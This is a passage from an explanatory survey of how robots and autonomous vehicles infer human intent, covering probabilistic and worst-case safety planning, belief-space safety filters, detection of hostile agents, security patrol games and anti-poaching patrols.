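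Trautman tested this in a dining hall at Caltech at peak hours, over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that expected people to make room and allowed for several possible destinations. The cooperative planner did about as well as human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre. (Overhead cameras tracked the diners, so the robot had a better view than its own sensors would have given it.)

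Expecting cooperation is also risky, because someone looking at a phone may not make room. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that robots both underestimate and overestimate people's willingness to share space, in sparse crowds as well as dense ones. For example, a car may creep across a junction because it underestimates that willingness, or a robot may push into a stream of pedestrians too quickly because it overestimates it.

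Predicting everyone's adjustments together also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that covering the possibilities requires about 2²ⁿᵀ samples for n people and a plan of T steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for five people and ten steps. The paper reduces this to about 2ⁿ, or 32 for five people, by reasoning about whole families of paths, such as passing someone on the left or the right.

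### Limiting the chance of a collision

A chance constraint lets the robot take small risks. The planner may use any plan that satisfies

P(collision at step t) ≤ p, for every step t

where the designer chooses p, for example 1%. The stricter alternative, as *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) explains, is to avoid every position that another vehicle has any chance of occupying. If the forecast is a bell curve, that rules out everywhere, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero.

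*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) limits the chance of hitting anybody at a given step. This matters because small risks add up. If a path carries an independent 1% risk of hitting each of ten people, the chance of hitting at least one is 9.6%. Risks also add up over time, and a limit on each step doesn't control the total. A plan with a 1% risk at each of 20 steps could have a total risk of nearly 20%, though it will usually be lower because one near miss tends to account for the risk at several neighbouring steps.

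*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) shows how a planner can apply the constraint in real time. The planner makes many random variations of its previous plan and estimates the collision risk of each. It rejects any whose risk exceeds the limit and averages the rest, giving more weight to those that better meet its objectives. The robot then carries out the first action and plans again.

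The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities. Overconfident forecasts can lead the robot to hit people far more often than its nominal 1% limit allows, while underconfident ones make it freeze. Serfling and colleagues also warn of "probability dilution", in which extreme uncertainty makes a robot less cautious. Suppose a path is dangerous only if a person is standing on one particular square metre. If the robot knows the person is somewhere within 10 square metres, the risk is 10%, and a 2% limit forbids the path. If the robot knows only that the person is somewhere within 100 square metres, the risk falls to 1% and the same path becomes acceptable.

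Planning with the probabilities can be very safe when they are accurate, as in Liu and colleagues' simulated junction, where the other drivers behaved as the planner's model assumed.

### Plans that branch later

A robot can also put off the decision with a contingency plan, which starts with one set of moves and branches later. One of the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested works this way.

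The woman at the kerb is 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car brakes lightly (1.5 metres per second squared) for one second, it slows to about 45 km/h and is 27 metres from her. A gentle stop from that speed takes 26 metres, so the car can still stop comfortably if she steps out, or speed up again with little delay if she doesn't. If it had kept its speed for that second, it would be 26 metres away and would need 32 for a gentle stop.

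*CoPlanner* (2025), a motion planner for driverless cars, scores such a plan by adding the cost of the shared first segment to a combined cost for the branches. One way to combine them is to weight each branch by the robot's belief:

total cost = cost of shared segment + Σ b(θ) × cost of branch θ

The robot's belief about intent affects how comfortable each branch of its plan is, but a strict contingency plan requires every branch to be safe, however improbable. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* with the example of a driver who might cut in. Until the driver commits, the car needs a response both to a cut-in and to the driver staying in lane. By contrast, a chance constraint of 1% would let the car ignore a cut-in that has a 0.5% probability.

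Zheng and colleagues contrast this with a reactive planner, which follows its normal plan until it detects the cut-in and then switches to a fallback such as a hard stop. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use branching plans for what other people might do.

At some point the car has to act as if it knows what the person intends. Zheng and colleagues give a probability of 95% as an example threshold, and note that what follows is only as reliable as the inference that produced the probability. A contingency plan also covers only the outcomes on its list, and it assumes that the person's intent will be clear by the time the plan's branches separate. If the woman at the kerb still hasn't given any sign after one second, the car has to start braking to a stop. The list also grows quickly, since four people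 with three possible intents each make 81 combinations.

### Guarding against the worst case

A robot can do something that looks harmless and still make a crash inevitable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car is doing 50 km/h when a pedestrian is standing in its lane 10 metres ahead. An emergency stop takes 14 metres, so if the car can't swerve, a crash is already inevitable even though the car hasn't hit anyone yet.

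Reachability analysis finds in advance the states from which a robot can't guarantee its safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the analysis as a game between two players. In the paper's example, one aircraft tries to stay at least five miles from another, which tries to get closer. The analysis finds every state from which the second aircraft could get within five miles whatever the first one does.

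The calculation gives each state s a value V(s), which is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it does its best and the opponent does its worst:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxᵤ minₐ V(s′) }

g(s) is the current margin, such as the distance to the pedestrian minus the minimum allowed distance, and it is negative if the robot has already failed. The robot's action is u, the opponent's action is a, and s′ is the state that follows from both. Read from the right, the formula has the opponent pick the action that leaves the robot worst off, and the robot pick the action that makes this worst outcome as good as possible. The outer "min" keeps the smaller of that outcome and the current margin, because one collision is enough to fail. If V(s) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe forever. For the car 10 metres from the pedestrian, g is positive and V is negative.

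V appears on both sides, so a program sets V equal to g everywhere and then applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass covers one more step into the future.

The opponent chooses after seeing the robot's action, an advantage no pedestrian has. Bansal and colleagues explain that the opponent doesn't have to be reacting to the robot. One of its possible actions will happen to be the worst response to the robot's choice, and the guarantee has to cover that action.

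A safety filter uses V to supervise another planner. Before each action, it checks the value of the state that would follow. It allows the action if that value is high enough and otherwise substitutes the action that best protects the robot. The planner can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, give this as the strongest reason to want a worst-case layer, since nobody can certify the safety of such a network by inspecting it.

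### What the guarantee costs

Planning for the worst case doesn't always prevent a robot from moving. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might need 1.25 seconds to get into the path of a car doing 50 km/h. Leaving aside the car's length, any delay in the brakes, and swerving, the car can stop in 14 metres, and it covers 17 metres in 1.25 seconds. If it is more than 14 metres away when she steps off, it can stop, and if it is less than 17 metres away, it will get past her first. It always has at least one safe action, so it can keep its speed.

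If she might run at twice that pace, the car gets past first only if it is within 9 metres. Between 9 and 14 metres it can neither stop in time nor get past, so it must slow to about 31 km/h before it comes within 14 metres. How much the guarantee slows the car therefore depends heavily on the limits that the engineer assumes for the opponent. If they are too generous, the car has to drive very slowly past everybody, and if they are too tight, the guarantee does not hold for someone who exceeds them.

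Computing time is the other difficulty. The usual method stores V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. With 31 points per variable, four variables need about 900,000 cells, and 18 variables would need more than 10²⁶. Engineers have usually computed V in advance, which takes minutes or hours, and looked up the values while the robot was moving. Weekly and Bayen point out that the stored values go out of date when conditions change, such as when the wind picks up or a new obstacle appears. On a workstation graphics card, their solver takes 9 milliseconds for a three-variable pursuit problem and 16 for a four-variable one, which is fast enough to recompute V continually.

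That is still too few variables for most encounters between a car and a person. For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but then the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

### Putting the belief into the state

Pedestrians and Segway riders can move at very different speeds, and a car passing one has to prepare accordingly. An ordinary safety filter that can't distinguish between them has to prepare for both, and it treats the uncertainty as permanent.

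Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, changed this by making the robot's belief part of the state. The value is now V(s, b), where b is the belief over types:

V(s, b) = min{ g(s), maxᵤ minₐ V(s′, b′) }

The opponent's action now both moves the opponent and gives the robot evidence, which updates the robot's belief from b to b′. The opponent is also now restricted to actions that are possible for at least one type whose probability is ε (epsilon) or more, a threshold the designer sets.

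In the main example, a pedestrian can move across the road in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can move in only one direction, at up to 8 metres per second. With a threshold of 0.2, the car prepares for both if its belief in "Segway rider" is 0.3. If the belief falls to 0.1, the car prepares only for what a pedestrian could do and can pass more closely.

If the probability of "Segway rider" climbs back above 0.2, the faster speeds count again at once. The calculation of V already includes this possibility, because it projects the belief forward in time along with the positions. A filter that deleted improbable types would leave the robot unprepared if later behavior made one of them likely again.

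The calculation also accounts for deception, since the opponent's best strategy may be to keep the robot uncertain. In one simulated trial, the human alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for more than four seconds. The car then turned left, which drew the human into moving in a direction that a Segway rider couldn't. This showed that the human was a pedestrian, so the car could safely turn right and pass in front. The car probed in this way because it was the safest way to get by, although nobody had programmed it to probe.

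### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. At every moment, the robot must assign a probability of at least ε to at least one type that could take the opponent's next action. The hypothesis fails if the opponent does something that only the set-aside types could do.

Suppose the car's belief in "Segway rider" is 0.1 and the human suddenly moves at 5 metres per second. No pedestrian in the model can do that, so the hypothesis has failed. The belief in "Segway rider" will jump at the next update, but the car may already be too close. Lowering ε makes such failures rarer and the car more cautious. At zero, every type counts and the filter is back to the ordinary worst case. (A robot can also track how well its model of the person is working and become more cautious when the model does badly.)

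Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on a simplified version with five variables, small enough for a grid. They ran 1,000 trials for each planner, with and without an opponent that broke the hypothesis by using types with probabilities as low as 0.05.

| Planner | Failures, hypothesis true | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
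| Guards against every type that is not improbable now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

When the hypothesis was true, the belief-space planner was as safe as the worst-case planner and nearly as fast as the one that acted on its best guess. It was hardly safer than the planner in the second row, which dropped improbable types without allowing for their return, when the hypothesis was false.

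### A deceptive pedestrian

The full version has 18 variables, of which seven describe the positions and motion of the car and the human and eleven describe the belief. That is far too many for a grid, so the belief-space filter and the purely physical filter it was compared with were both neural approximations. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports 1,000 trials against a human trained to cause failures. With the belief-space filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With the physical filter, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

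More trials count as completed than as safe, so "completed" seems to mean only that the car didn't run out of its ten seconds. The safe rates match the failure rates that Hu and colleagues gave in 2023, so these are probably the same trials. The 2023 paper gives a more useful count, which combines failures and time-outs. Together they made up 5.9% of trials with the belief-space filter and 84.6% with the physical one, so the car got through safely and on time in about 94% of trials with the first and 15% with the second.

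The worst-case filter was less safe most likely because the neural network learned a poor approximation of a very demanding problem. In theory the filter should be at least as safe, and in the small version it never failed. The results of the comparison therefore depend as much on what current training methods can learn as on the two ideas.

Hu and colleagues also tried other simulated humans.

| Simulated human | Physical filter: failed (failed or timed out) | Belief-space filter: failed (failed or timed out) |
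|---|---|---|
| Adversary that keeps to the inference hypothesis | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Same adversary, free to break it | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary that ignores the car's belief | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Person walking to a goal, with some randomness | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The belief-space filter did better on every measure in the last row, which is the closest to ordinary traffic. The second row is the best argument for worst-case planning. There, the filter failed in more than a third of trials once the adversary could do things that the car had set aside as improbable, and an intruder would look for chances to do such things.

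### Certifying the filter with test runs

A neural safety filter isn't proven safe, but engineers can measure how often it fails in trials and calculate how much higher its true failure rate might be. Conformal prediction does this with held-out trials and doesn't require knowledge of how the network works. If a filter has no failures in 300 random trials, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a filter that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300.

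Hu applied the same reasoning to the belief-space filter. The program picks N starting states at random from those the filter considers safe, simulates ten seconds from each, and counts the failures, k. It then finds a failure rate q that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.00001

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were q. When it is as small as one in 100,000, the program can be very confident that the true rate is no higher than q.

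The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19%. The upper bound on the failure rate was 2.66%, which certifies the filter as safe at least 97.34% of the time.

Most of the failures happened because the inference hypothesis broke down. It did so in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 runs (0.5%). Requiring a larger safety margin everywhere raised the certified figure to 98.7%, but a larger margin also makes the filter reject many situations that it could have handled.

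Hu instead trained a second network to predict, from the starting state, whether the inference would hold up for the next ten seconds. It flagged 4.67% of the starting states in a test set as untrustworthy. With those excluded, another 20,000 runs produced 107 failures, which certifies 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of them. The other six had some other cause, compared with 100 before, so the network seems to have also screened out some starts that were dangerous for other reasons.

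The higher figure doesn't cover the situations that the network flags. For those, Hu suggests handing control back to a human driver or switching to a more cautious filter. But the driver may have only seconds to react, and the cautious filter usually ran out of time in the earlier trials.

The bound's main limitation is that it is guaranteed only for the opponent Hu tested, a single adversarial policy that stayed the same throughout. Hu expects milder opponents to cause no more failures than this one, which is plausible and fits the last two rows of the table. A cleverer opponent could cause many more. In the 2023 trials, giving the same adversary more freedom raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%, and a certificate based on the restricted adversary would not have revealed this increase.

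The bound also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the kinds of encounter that occur. But people change how they behave around a car that always gives way, so the certificate would need new trials once they had got used to the car.

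## How are hostile agents told apart from harmless ones?

A guard robot that mistakes a visitor for an attacker may get an innocent person detained or hurt, whereas a self-driving car that wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step out usually loses only a few seconds. Attackers are also far rarer than pedestrians, so engineers have few examples to learn from, and the next attacker may not behave like any of them.

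Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, describe a military version of the problem. Soldiers clear a building, then leave a few small robots and sensors to keep it secure while they move on to the next one. The robots have to tell potentially hostile people from friendly soldiers and non-combatants. Young and Kott say false alarms are the main remaining difficulty even in the simpler task of detecting that somebody is there.

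### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in 10,000 people who approach a guarded building is hostile, and a robot sees someone do something that hostile people are 100 times as likely to do as harmless people. The odds that this person is hostile rise from 1 to 9,999 to 100 to 9,999, which is a probability of only about 1%.

When attackers are rare, most of the people a robot flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of a million visitors are hostile, and the robot flags a behavior shown by half of the hostile visitors and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 50 attackers and about 5,000 innocent people, and miss the other 50 attackers. The same behavior would be nearly conclusive evidence of hostility if attackers were common.

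| Share of visitors who are hostile | Probability of hostility after the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Combining evidence from several behaviours makes attackers easier to identify. If one agent in 10,000 is an attacker, a second behaviour that is equally strong evidence raises the probability that an observed agent is hostile to 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. The detector in *Detection of suspicious behavior from a sparse set of multiagent interactions* combines evidence by picking out trigger events in a person's encounters with others and turning them into a degree of suspicion.

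As with a pedestrian's repeated steps towards the kerb, though, each piece of evidence counts in full only if it is independent of the others. If a drone hovers beside a power station twice in an hour because its owner is filming a falcon's nest on the chimney, the second visit adds little evidence of hostile intent beyond the first.

Whether a probability of 1% justifies doing anything depends on what the robot would do. If p is the probability of hostility, acting is worthwhile when

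p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to a harmless person

If there is a 1% chance that a visitor is hostile, a response is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than 99 times the harm it would do to an innocent visitor. Asking to see a pass easily meets that standard, but using force often doesn't.

### Known attacks and unfamiliar behaviour

A robot can look for behaviour that matches a known attack, or for behaviour that doesn't match anything normal. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2014), in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, explain when each approach makes sense. A library of hostile plans suits attacks that experts can describe in advance, such as a fist fight. Terrorist attacks on airports have very few recorded examples, and nobody can list every way an attacker might behave, so it is more natural to use a library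 of normal behaviour and raise an alarm for anything outside it.

Both kinds of library have to be complete, because a system fails to detect attacks that are missing from a library of attacks and raises false alarms about harmless behaviour that is missing from a library of normal behaviour. Anomaly alarms are also hard to rank, because there is no generally accepted measure of how far behaviour departs from normal.

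One anomaly detector divides the floor into squares and stores each normal walk as a sequence of squares. It flags any walk that doesn't match a stored sequence. If the squares are too small, it flags trivial differences, and if they are too large, it misses real ones. It was tested on simulated walks, which were noisy copies of a few paths from surveillance video. At some settings, it caught every abnormal walk without a false alarm.

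On data from a commercial camera tracker, the program wrongly flagged four of 164 normal walks, or 2.4%. At an entrance that 5,000 people use every day, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms a day. The program also flagged both cases of abnormal behaviour tested in this data, one person who turned back and one who stood still for a long time, but two cases are too few to show how often it would miss someone.

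Even when a library of attacks includes a rare one, ranking explanations by probability nearly always puts a more common explanation first. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore rank explanations by expected cost to the observer. In their example, an airport passenger bends down, and the camera can't show whether she is putting an article down or picking one up. The probabilities are 0.4 for putting it down and 0.6 for picking it up, so a ranking by probability favours the innocent explanation. But they give an abandoned article a cost of 10 and a collected one a cost of 0. Multiplying by the probabilities gives expected costs of 4 and 0, so the program ranks the abandoned article first.

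This makes the ranking sensitive to the costs an engineer chooses. If an attack is given a cost of one million, even a probability of one in 10,000 produces an expected cost of 100, and every passenger becomes a suspect. An earlier program for simulated air combat had a similar fault, since it always assumed that an ambiguous turn was the start of a missile attack, however unlikely that was. The costs in these examples also cover only harm to the observer. They would have to include harm to the passenger before the ranking could be used to decide whether to stop her.

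### Which target is the attacker after?

Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues (2015), in *A Generative Game-Theoretic Framework for Adversarial Plan Recognition*, replaced the handwritten plan library with a computer-generated one. Their program projects how the situation might develop and builds a set of Markov games, in which attacker and defender act repeatedly and their actions change the situation. A Nash equilibrium of each game gives a plan for the attacker and a best response for the defender. The program then infers how probable each plan is and selects a response. They tried it on an urban warfare scenario.

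*Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) describes this work and a 2016 successor as a two-phase method. One phase uses inverse planning to estimate the probability of each possible intention, and the other uses a separate game for each hostile intention to work out the defence. If an intruder could be heading for a fuel store or a radio mast, the guard would have an estimate of which is likelier and a prepared response to each. Shen and How point out that the method doesn't account for an intruder who acts to mislead the inference.

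Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, put the inference inside the game. An attacker walks across a map towards one of several targets. At each step the defender, who doesn't know which target it is, chooses one to protect. Against a defender whose choice depends only on the attacker's current position, each step costs the attacker

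d + q × f

where d is the cost of taking time, q is the extra cost when the defender protects the right target, and f is the probability of that happening at the attacker's current position. The attacker looks for the path with the lowest total.

Suppose d is 0 and q is 10. On a direct route, f is 0.5 for one step and 0.9 for the other three, because their direction gives the target away, so the total penalty is 32. A six-step detour with f at 0.5 for every step has a total penalty of 30, so the attacker prefers it. If each step also adds a time penalty of 2, the totals become 40 for the direct route and 42 for the detour, so the attacker takes the direct route.

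The defender can also change the map to make an attacker reveal its target sooner. In one example, an attacker could walk an entire four-step path without revealing which of two targets it was heading for. Blocking three moves forced it to reveal its target after at most two steps. On another map, with two equally likely targets, penalizing three of the attacker's moves raised the defender's expected score from 30.0 to 43.3. Similarly, a building manager could lock a connecting door so that laboratory and canteen visitors separate at the entrance.

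All these games assume that the person is an attacker. They help work out where an intruder is going, but they include no type for a lost visitor.

### Asking someone to stop

Shen and How included a harmless type of person in their simulated checkpoint, where somebody approaches from 12 units away and a robot has ten rounds in which to give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare. A harmless person stops with probability 0.60 after a hand signal, 0.75 after the loudspeaker and 0.90 after a flare. Because flares are unpleasant, the robot's penalty for using one on a harmless person is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the loudspeaker and 0.1 for a hand signal.

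Suppose, for simplicity, that an attacker always keeps walking after a loudspeaker warning, while a harmless person does so with probability 0.25. Each ignored warning then multiplies the odds of hostility by four. If one person in 10,000 is an attacker, seven ignored warnings raise the probability of hostility from 0.01% to 62%.

However, a deaf visitor would also ignore all seven warnings. If one visitor in 1,000 is deaf, there are ten deaf visitors for every attacker, so the probability that someone who ignores seven warnings is an attacker is about 9%. A robot without "deaf visitor" on its list of types would become overconfident that the visitor is an attacker, and repeating the loudspeaker warning would increase its confidence further. A hand signal can distinguish the deaf visitor from the attacker, unless the attacker also stops to look harmless.

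### Dangerous drivers at a junction

Aoude and How (2009), in *Using Support Vector Machines and Bayesian Filtering for Classifying Agent Intentions*, had a car judge whether another vehicle approaching a four-way stop was dangerous. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. Once a second, it labelled the vehicle "harmless" or "dangerous" from its distance, speed and heading. A Bayesian filter combined the labels:

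P(next label is harmless) = (h + 1) ÷ (h + k + 2)

Here h is the number of "harmless" labels so far and k is the number of "dangerous" ones. The car treated the vehicle as dangerous if the result was below 0.8. The result started at 0.5, so the car treated every vehicle as dangerous at first, and a vehicle needed three "harmless" labels in a row to change that. After one "dangerous" label, it needed seven "harmless" ones.

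In 60 simulated approaches, the program flagged all 30 dangerous vehicles and nine of the 30 harmless ones. A version that gave recent labels more weight flagged three harmless vehicles but missed two dangerous ones. Aoude and How calculated that 77% of the original version's alarms were correct, compared with about 90% of the revised version's.

Those percentages depend on half the vehicles being dangerous. If one driver in 1,000 were dangerous and the program made errors at the same rates, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct in the original version, and about one in 110 in the revised one.

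The test also didn't measure hostility. It counted a vehicle as "dangerous" if it ran the stop sign or hit the car, which might happen because the driver was drunk or the road was slippery. The cause hardly matters for avoiding a crash, since the car should keep clear of the vehicle either way, but a guard deciding whether to call the police needs to know whether the act was hostile.

### Patrols that attackers can watch

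A defender can avoid judging individuals by arranging patrols so that any attacker does badly. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a randomised patrol, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. The attacker knows how often a guard visits each place but not where the guard will be at a given moment. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's popularity to deployments such as ARMOR, which Los Angeles International Airport used.

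Suppose a robot can guard either a server room or a storeroom. A thief gains 3 from raiding the server room if it is unguarded, 1 from raiding the storeroom if it is unguarded, and nothing from raiding a guarded room. If the robot guards the server room with probability x, the thief's expected gain is 3 × (1 − x) from the server room and x from the storeroom. At x = 0.75, both are 0.75. The owner loses 5 in a successful raid on the server room and 1 in a successful raid on the storeroom, so at this x the owner's expected loss is 0.75 if the thief chooses the storeroom.

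A Bayesian Stackelberg game has several types of attacker, each with its own preferences and probability. For example, some intruders might be vandals, who value the storeroom at 3 and the server room at 1. With these numbers, the robot should keep the same schedule unless more than six in seven attackers are vandals, because a raid on the server room does much more damage than one on the storeroom. The robot plans its whole patrol using the probability of each type, so it never has to decide which type a particular person is.

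### Attackers who make mistakes

At x = 0.75, the thief has no reason to prefer either room. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent thief picks the room that is better for the owner, which gives an expected loss of 0.75. If the thief picks the server room instead, the expected loss is 5 × 0.25, or 1.25. If thieves choose at random, it is 1.0, a third more than under the standard assumption.

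Quantal response removes this assumption. It is the game-theoretic form of the Boltzmann-rational model. It replaces Q with each target's expected value to the attacker under the current patrol, and β with λ (lambda). Against thieves with λ = 1, guarding the server room 90% of the time reduces the owner's expected loss from 1.0 to about 0.76.

Rahman and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning on simulated networks that used decoys against hackers. Planning for a fallible attacker improved the defender's results by 46% to 175%, including when the defender had misjudged how rational the attacker was. Most of the gain came from how the plans handled ties between targets, though the researchers had expected it to come from spreading decoys over more targets. In one network, the standard solution left nine targets equally attractive to the attacker, though attacks on some did far more damage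 than attacks on others. The defender did worst against a moderately confused attacker (λ of about 0.5) rather than a perfectly rational one. All the attackers were simulated, so the percentages don't measure how much a real network would gain.

The first field use of quantal response was PROTECT, a system for scheduling US Coast Guard patrols in ports. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) also describes an alternative called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose from the attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. Rahman and colleagues note that MATCH can do better when the numbers in the behavioural model are wrong, which is likely when few attacks have taken place.

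### Rangers and poachers

Wildlife parks provide more data because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols. It treats poachers as imperfectly rational and learns their behaviour from patrol records.

As few as one in 200 of those records reports poaching, and the records that report none are unreliable because rangers may have walked past a well-hidden snare. PAWS trains several classifiers, each of which ignores reports of no poaching from places where rangers patrolled less than a certain distance. All the classifiers keep every report of poaching, because a snare proves that a poacher was there.

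Xu and colleagues then sent rangers to rarely patrolled areas of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, without telling them which areas PAWS considered risky. The table shows the share of one-kilometre squares where the rangers found signs of poaching.

| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% (6 of 18) | 24% (5 of 21) | 20% (2 of 10) |
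| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% (17 of 36) | 21% (7 of 34) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% (14 of 42) | 13% (5 of 40) | 0% (0 of 36) |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% (7 of 22) | 8% (2 of 25) | 0% |

The results from Cambodia are more convincing than those from Uganda. In Uganda, rangers walked further in each high-risk square than in each low-risk one (about 4 kilometres against 1.3 in the first trial), and rangers who walk further find more snares. In the first Cambodian trial, rangers on motorbikes covered about 2.4 kilometres in each square, whether high-risk or low-risk, and still found poaching only where PAWS had predicted a medium or high risk.

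False alarms also do much less harm here than at a checkpoint. Rangers found nothing in about two-thirds of the high-risk squares in Srepok, but each false alarm only wasted a trip. PAWS predicts the risk of a place, so its mistakes don't make anyone a suspect.

Patrols also change what poachers do. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) analysed records from two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. They estimated how earlier patrols affected the chance of finding poaching, allowing for the current patrol effort and each square's general appeal to poachers. An increase of one standard deviation in patrol effort in one year cut the odds of finding poaching in the next by about 26%. Over shorter periods the effect was generally smaller, as little as 4%.

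Removing snares seemed to deter poachers more than patrolling did, probably because poachers rarely see the rangers. In one park, only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were direct sightings of poachers, and 54 of those sightings led to an arrest or a fine.

The 2020 analysis also found more poaching in a square after rangers had detected it in neighbouring squares, and attributes this to poachers moving a short distance away. A gang working across the whole area that season could produce the same pattern, so the evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for deterrence.

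Drones can extend a patrol by detecting people, but whether someone walking through a park at night is a poacher or a villager looking for a lost goat must be inferred separately. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes SPOT, a program that looks for people in thermal video from drones. SPOT detected people in a test by the conservation group Air Shepherd.

### Robots on patrol

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, tested patrol robots against a simulated intruder. The intruder succeeds if it spends 30, 90 or 180 seconds at one location in a building without a robot arriving. It watches the patrol and uses a small neural network to learn when each location is likely to stay clear and to choose when to attack.

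The simulations used three maps and teams of 1 to 12 robots. When it had an hour, the learning intruder succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 52% for one that struck at a random time and place. When it had only five minutes, it succeeded in 60%. Larger teams stopped the intruder more often, but even a team of 12 failed 44% of the time.

Patrols that chose each turn at random did worst, allowing the learning intruder to succeed in 74% of attempts. The best of the other strategies held it to 64%. Robots that turn at random are hard to predict, but they sometimes leave a large area empty for a long time, and the intruder can see that. A Stackelberg patrol is also random, but it sets how often the robots visit each place.

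Recordings of three real robots in an office gave similar results. Given 20 minutes to watch and a 90-second task, the learning intruder would have succeeded in 21 of 25 recordings (84%) and the random intruder in 18 (72%). The sample is small, with a difference of only three attempts, and nobody actually broke in.

In the test, an intrusion counts as stopped as soon as a robot arrives, on the assumption that the robot will recognise the intruder. But Ward and colleagues have in mind a trusted person who has turned hostile and whose presence raises no concern. A robot might reach such a person planting a listening device, see only an employee kneeling by a socket, and move on.

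### Who decides what looks suspicious?

The most serious objection to these systems is that they learn what is suspicious from incomplete or biased examples. Aoude and How wrote the labelling rules themselves, and a driver who approached fast but stopped in time could be dangerous under the training rules but harmless under the testing rules. An anomaly detector learns from the people who walked past the camera, so it may flag a wheelchair user only because the recordings didn't include one. Crime records also depend on where guards looked. If rangers patrol one valley more than another, they find more snares there, and a program that learns from the totals will send them back to the same valley.

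Shen and How generate a range of hostile behaviours by computer, varying how rational and how deceptive the attacker is, so that the robot doesn't depend on a short list from experts. This covers more kinds of attacker, but the model of harmless behaviour is still as narrow as before, and that narrowness causes false alarms. Aoude and How proposed training on data from real traffic, which would improve the model of ordinary drivers but would include very few hostile ones.

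Xu and colleagues have the strongest reply, because they tested their predictions in rarely patrolled places and kept the predictions from the rangers. If PAWS had merely learned where rangers used to go, it should have done badly there. But their way of planning cautious patrols could bring some of the bias back. It scores each square as

chance of finding poaching × (1 − β × uncertainty)

where β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how cautious the plan is (not the rationality coefficient). A higher β sends rangers away from squares where the prediction is uncertain, and those tend to be the squares with few past patrols. Xu and colleagues suggest that parks could also use the uncertainty to decide where to collect more data, which would send some rangers the other way.

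A similar check is harder to do on people. Rangers can search a low-risk square for snares, but if a guard turns away a suspicious visitor who then goes home, nobody learns whether the visitor was dangerous. The record may still list the incident as a threat averted.

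## Can an adversary defeat the inference by deception?

A robot cannot identify an attacker who behaves exactly as a harmless visitor would, because every likelihood ratio is then one and the odds of hostility never change. To attack, however, the attacker must at some point do something a harmless visitor would not, such as break into a fuel store. The defender therefore needs to know how far an attacker can get before departures from harmless behaviour reveal it.

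### What imitation costs

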